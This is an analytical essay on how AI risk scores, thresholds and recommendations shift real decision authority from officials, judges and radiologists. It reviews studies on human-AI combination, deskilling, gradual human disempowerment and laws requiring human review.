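Suppose 1,000 residents ask to be exempt from compulsory evacuation. The system decides a request when its confidence about whether the house will flood is at least 90%, and an official decides the other 200. A technician then lowers the cut-off to 80%, which leaves the official with only 90 requests. She no longer decides 110 of the requests she would have decided before, although her title and formal powers are the same.

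The system's confidence is also a poor guide to which cases need a person. A widow may ask to stay in a house that is 99% certain to flood. Because the forecast is clear, the system refuses her request without anyone hearing from her, although whether to force her out is one of the hardest questions in any of the cases. Meanwhile, the official reviews houses that may or may not flood, which the system can probably forecast better than a person can.

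Hill has no data on how often thresholds shift control in this way. He doesn't assume that people should see more cases, because human reviewers can be biased, overloaded or politically motivated. He wants researchers to find out who sets the thresholds and which cases people no longer see as a result.

### What happens when people override a forecast

A judge who jails a man whom an algorithm would release may be overriding the forecast, because she thinks he is more dangerous than his score suggests. Or she may accept the score and override the valuation, because she thinks even that much risk is too high. Most of the evidence concerns overrides of the forecast, which researchers can check against what defendants go on to do. Nothing a defendant does can show that overriding the valuation was a mistake.

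*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people alone did better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

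One experiment they discuss used the same AI accuracy and the same screen layout for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it don't. AI has improved a great deal since the experiments, which date from 2020 to mid-2023, so more tasks now probably resemble the hotel reviews. But researchers scored people on accuracy, error or quality by a standard fixed in advance, so we can learn little from the results about whether a person should choose that standard.

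Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used real bail decisions to test judges' forecasts separately from their leniency. They compared each judge with a rule that releases the same share of defendants, so a judge who releases 80 of every 100 is compared with a rule that releases the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If she overrides the algorithm only because she is more lenient than its recommendations, she will do as well as the rule. If more of the people she releases miss court or commit new offences than under the rule, she has chosen the wrong people to release. As in the New York bail study, the researchers used differences between judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

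The NBER paper *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* examines a large American city where judges saw both a risk score and a recommendation. The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% of all judges did no better than a coin toss.

The remaining tenth beat the algorithm. These judges were spread evenly from strict to lenient, so in this court skill at forecasting had little to do with how much risk a judge would accept. The better judges seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested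 for a serious violent offence. Angelova and colleagues make a strong case against letting most judges correct the forecast, but they deliberately chose a method that leaves open how many defendants a judge should release.

### Why good advice may not help

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that helps explain the losses. In it, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five specialists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%.

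The AI's figures helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and hurt when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its opinion as separate evidence even though both had looked at the same X-ray. In a simplified form of their model,

final odds = (odds from her own reading) × (strength of the AI's evidence)ᵇ

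Here b is the weight the radiologist gives the AI. Suppose a shadow on the X-ray leads her to put the odds of disease at 4 to 1. The AI has detected only the same shadow, and its output alone would also multiply the odds by four.

| How she uses the AI's output | Final odds | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that it adds nothing new | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Treats it as separate evidence, with full weight (b = 1) | 16 to 1 | 94% |
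| Treats it as separate evidence, with half weight (b = 0.5) | 8 to 1 | 89% |

Counting the shadow twice makes her overconfident, and giving the AI too little weight only partly corrects this. If her only mistake were giving the AI too little weight, it would still help her, but less than it should.

The radiologists stated a probability and then separately recommended whether to follow up. The errors already appear in the probabilities, so they began in the forecasts, regardless of how bad the radiologists thought it was to miss a disease. The AI in the experiment dates from 2019 and used only the X-ray. A newer system that also used the patient's history might remove some of the radiologists' advantage without correcting the double counting.

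Results from a working hospital system look more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists reading more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, as the hospitals introduced an AI system in stages. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but 12% by the second year. Each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled, while diagnostic speed and patient mortality stayed about the same.

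The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists had learned to trust a good system, or that they had stopped checking it as closely. It is hard to tell which just from how often they agreed with it. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them, so people in the same formal role exercised very different amounts of real authority.

When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that the later scan showed no clot. This suggests many false alarms, though treatment may have dissolved some of the clots. Some radiologists may also have reported a clot they were unsure about because missing one can kill the patient. Their diagnosis would then partly reflect a judgement about which error is worse, but a study of accuracy would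 count a false alarm as a bad forecast.

### What a person at the bedside knows

People can improve even a superior forecast if they know something it leaves out. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, looked for such knowledge among doctors treating acute bleeding in the gut. A standard score based on nine facts about the patient predicts who will need hospital treatment. The researchers grouped patients with the same score and asked whether, within each group, doctors had admitted the patients who went on to do badly. For most scores they had, so the doctors must have noticed something the score leaves out, perhaps by examining the patients.

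Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) applied a more general version of this test to X-rays in a companion paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. Algorithms often beat people on average, but human judgement improved the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify those patients in advance. A hospital could therefore ask for a doctor's opinion only where it helps.

These results give people a continuing role in prediction, though it may shrink as hospitals record more. When a nurse types "grey and clammy" into the notes, for example, the machine gets some of the information that only she had. The results have no bearing on valuation. A doctor who can see that a patient is sicker than his score indicates has no special standing to decide whether the patient should spend his last month in hospital.

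### Recommendations that shift people's values

A judge who sees a risk score of 15% still has to decide whether 15% is too high. If the tool instead recommends releasing the defendant, whoever chose its threshold has already answered that question for her.

The economist Alex Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same, so better forecasts can't account for the change. Albright's results fit the explanation that recommendations reduce the blame judges face for mistakes. If a judge releases a man who then hurts someone, she can say she followed the recommendation.

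A recommendation may improve a judge's decisions. A judge who fears bad press will jail some people she would otherwise send home, and a recommendation can free her to release them. But whoever wrote the recommendation then has some of the real authority over how much risk the public must bear, while the judge keeps the formal authority.

Forecasts may change how people weigh their values, even without a recommendation. In 2021, Ben Green and Yiling Chen reported an experiment in which 2,140 members of the public played the part of government officials. In a task about home improvement loans, seeing an algorithm's risk estimates made participants more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. A likely reason is that the algorithm put a number on the risk of default but not on the applicant's need for a new roof. Professional officials might resist this effect better.

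Officials can also keep control and conceal it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes how judges in pretrial hearings invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge who cites high scores and ignores low ones has real authority, but the public hears about a forecast when it should hear about her views on punishment.

These studies show that people's valuations are easily moved, but none of them shows that a machine would value things better.

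### Losing the skill

People who rarely forecast for themselves may also become worse at noticing when the machine is wrong. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres where experienced doctors had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one potentially cancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the months afterwards, they found one in only 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The drop is worrying, although the study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of it.

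Older evidence from aviation suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. How well they did seemed to depend on how actively they normally followed what the automation was doing.

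Both studies concern detection and monitoring. It is much less clear whether people also get worse at weighing one good against another, because nobody has a test for it. Duncan (2026) argues in *How Do Workers Develop Good Judgment in the AI Era?* that they will. Duncan counts making tradeoffs and owning choices as part of judgement, and thinks people learn judgement by taking responsibility and seeing the results. Like Catalini and colleagues, Duncan worries that AI is automating the junior work that used to train people. This is plausible, but junior work often taught people to follow the firm's values without questioning them, so losing some of that training may not matter much.

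Forecasting may be good practice for valuing. Harford compares buying a forecast to having a language model write one's essay. The result may be excellent, but the person who prompted it has missed the thinking involved in drafting and redrafting. He also values scenario planning because it brings experts and decision-makers together to think about an uncertain future in a structured way. He cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

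A council that spends an evening working through a hypothetical levee failure might learn that the bridge would close before the nursing home was empty. Its members might find that they care about this far more than about the flooded shops they had been arguing over. They would learn neither from the machine's figure of 8% alone. To get this benefit, the council doesn't need to act on its own forecasts. It could hold the exercise every spring and still use the machine's figure when a flood threatens.

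### Institutions that need people less

A skilled and attentive public could still lose influence if institutions had less reason to listen to it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because these systems depend on people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. People can withhold their labour, money or obedience, which gives force to their formal rights.

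People could lose influence without any machine rebelling or anyone intending it. If AI systems do most of the work, a strike costs a firm little. If most tax revenue comes from the owners of those systems, a government has less to fear from unhappy citizens. Competition also weakens human control, because a firm that waits for human approval may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that makes its firms wait may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think each loss of influence would make the others more likely. For example, firms that no longer need workers could use their profits to lobby for laws that protect workers less.

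Oil-rich states are a partial precedent. Some governments that live on oil revenue have little need to tax their citizens and give them little say. But Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so rights that people secure early may last. Governments also court retired people, most of whom no longer work, because they vote. This is limited evidence that people can keep their influence without working, since governments still need the workers who expect to retire one day.

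Some critics reply that people with loyal and capable AI advisers would see the danger coming and use the advisers to resist it. Such advisers would help with threats that people had failed to notice, but they would help less with competition, because an adviser could correctly tell each firm that it will lose customers if it alone keeps its slow human approvals. The firms would need an agreement or a law that bound all of them.

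Competition is therefore a reason to doubt that voluntary human control will last, but it doesn't make the loss of control inevitable. It is also uncertain when the argument would apply, because no society has yet been able to do without most people's work.

### Laws that require a person

Several laws already require everyone in a market to keep a person involved. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Contracts, explicit consent and specific laws can create exceptions, usually with safeguards such as the right to have a person review the decision.

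A bank might try to escape the rule by having an employee click "approve", but European regulators have said that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay a loan. SCHUFA said it only supplied the score and lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at who had real authority, so a forecast can amount to a decision when the people who receive it add hardly any judgement of their own.

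Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to build real human authority into the design of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. An amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for those in products that other EU safety laws cover.

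California's ban on firing decisions made by AI alone, which takes effect in September 2026, covers a narrower case. How much it protects workers depends on what counts as a person's decision. A manager who approves fifty dismissals in a morning can't examine each case as closely as one who spends an hour hearing why someone missed three shifts.

Ben Green, who co-wrote the loan study, raised a broader objection in 2022 after surveying 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. Requiring it can make matters worse, because a person's presence reassures the public and lends legitimacy to a flawed system. It also lets agencies and suppliers shift blame for failures onto front-line staff, as in the cases Elish documented.

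The evidence on forecasts largely supports Green. Most judges in the bail study made the algorithm's results worse, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that giving people explanations or confidence levels did not significantly change how well they worked with AI. That is discouraging for Article 14, which relies on people being able to interpret a system's output.

Supporters of these laws can reply that catching errors is only one of their purposes. A worker facing dismissal may want to explain that her son was in hospital, and to have someone consider whether that should count. A manager could do this well even if she forecast absences less accurately than the software. Green's objection still applies if the manager lacks the time to listen or the power to keep the worker on. In that case, the law needs to guarantee both rather than drop the requirement, which would leave the worker with nobody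 to persuade.

Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they plan. He also wants the public to be able to review and reject their case. This is compatible with requiring a person to make the decision, and it would reveal which requirements work. Its weakness is that an agency can easily test whether its staff improve a forecast, but not whether they weigh a family emergency properly.

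### Settling the values first

If seeing a recommendation changes what people think matters, they could say what matters before they see it. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a more powerful bullet, and the city was deadlocked over the request. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who described the case in 1976, split the problem in two. Council members and other citizens decided how much weight to give to stopping power, the severity of injuries and the danger to bystanders. Experts then rated 80 bullets on those three qualities without knowing the weights. Combining the weights and ratings identified a bullet that had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to cause severe injury, and the council accepted it. This is a single case with no comparison group, but it shows that a public body can separate deciding what matters from rating the options.

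In a 2005 experiment by Eric Luis Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, people choosing a police chief tended to treat whichever qualifications the male candidate had as the important ones. The bias disappeared when they had to commit to their criteria before learning the candidate's sex. By analogy, fixing an evacuation threshold in advance may stop a council from deciding that needless evacuations matter little just because an AI recommends evacuating. Nobody seems to have tested this directly with AI recommendations.

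Albright's findings suggest another precaution, which is to give officials the forecast without a recommended action. The mayor can then compare the hydrologist's 8% with the council's threshold, whereas an instruction to evacuate may be based on a threshold the supplier chose. Officials could still make the forecast worse by changing it, as the radiologists did, so the town might also tell them to leave the figure alone unless they know something the system doesn't.

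Some researchers would instead divide the cases between people and AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence correctly, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's output. In an editorial announced by RSNA (2025), the North American radiologists' society, the physician Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, who also worked on the Agarwal experiment, argue for a clear separation of roles. Direct evidence is limited, since only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed assigned parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and the average gain (g = 0.22) could easily have been due to chance. Dividing the cases also leaves the valuation to the machine in its share of them, unless people have already set the threshold it uses.

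Officials will still need a power to override the system, because no threshold set in March will cover every case. The town could make them record the reason for each override. Suppose they override the system 80 times in a year. In 60 cases, an official knew something the system had no record of, such as a culvert blocked by a fallen tree. In the other 20, the official accepted the forecast but thought the order was wrong. The town can compare the 60 with what the river did, and let officials whose corrections were usually right keep correcting forecasts. That comparison can't show whether officials were right in the other 20, because they didn't dispute the forecast. If most of those cases concern people who wanted to stay in their own homes, the council should check whether it took that wish into account when it set the threshold.
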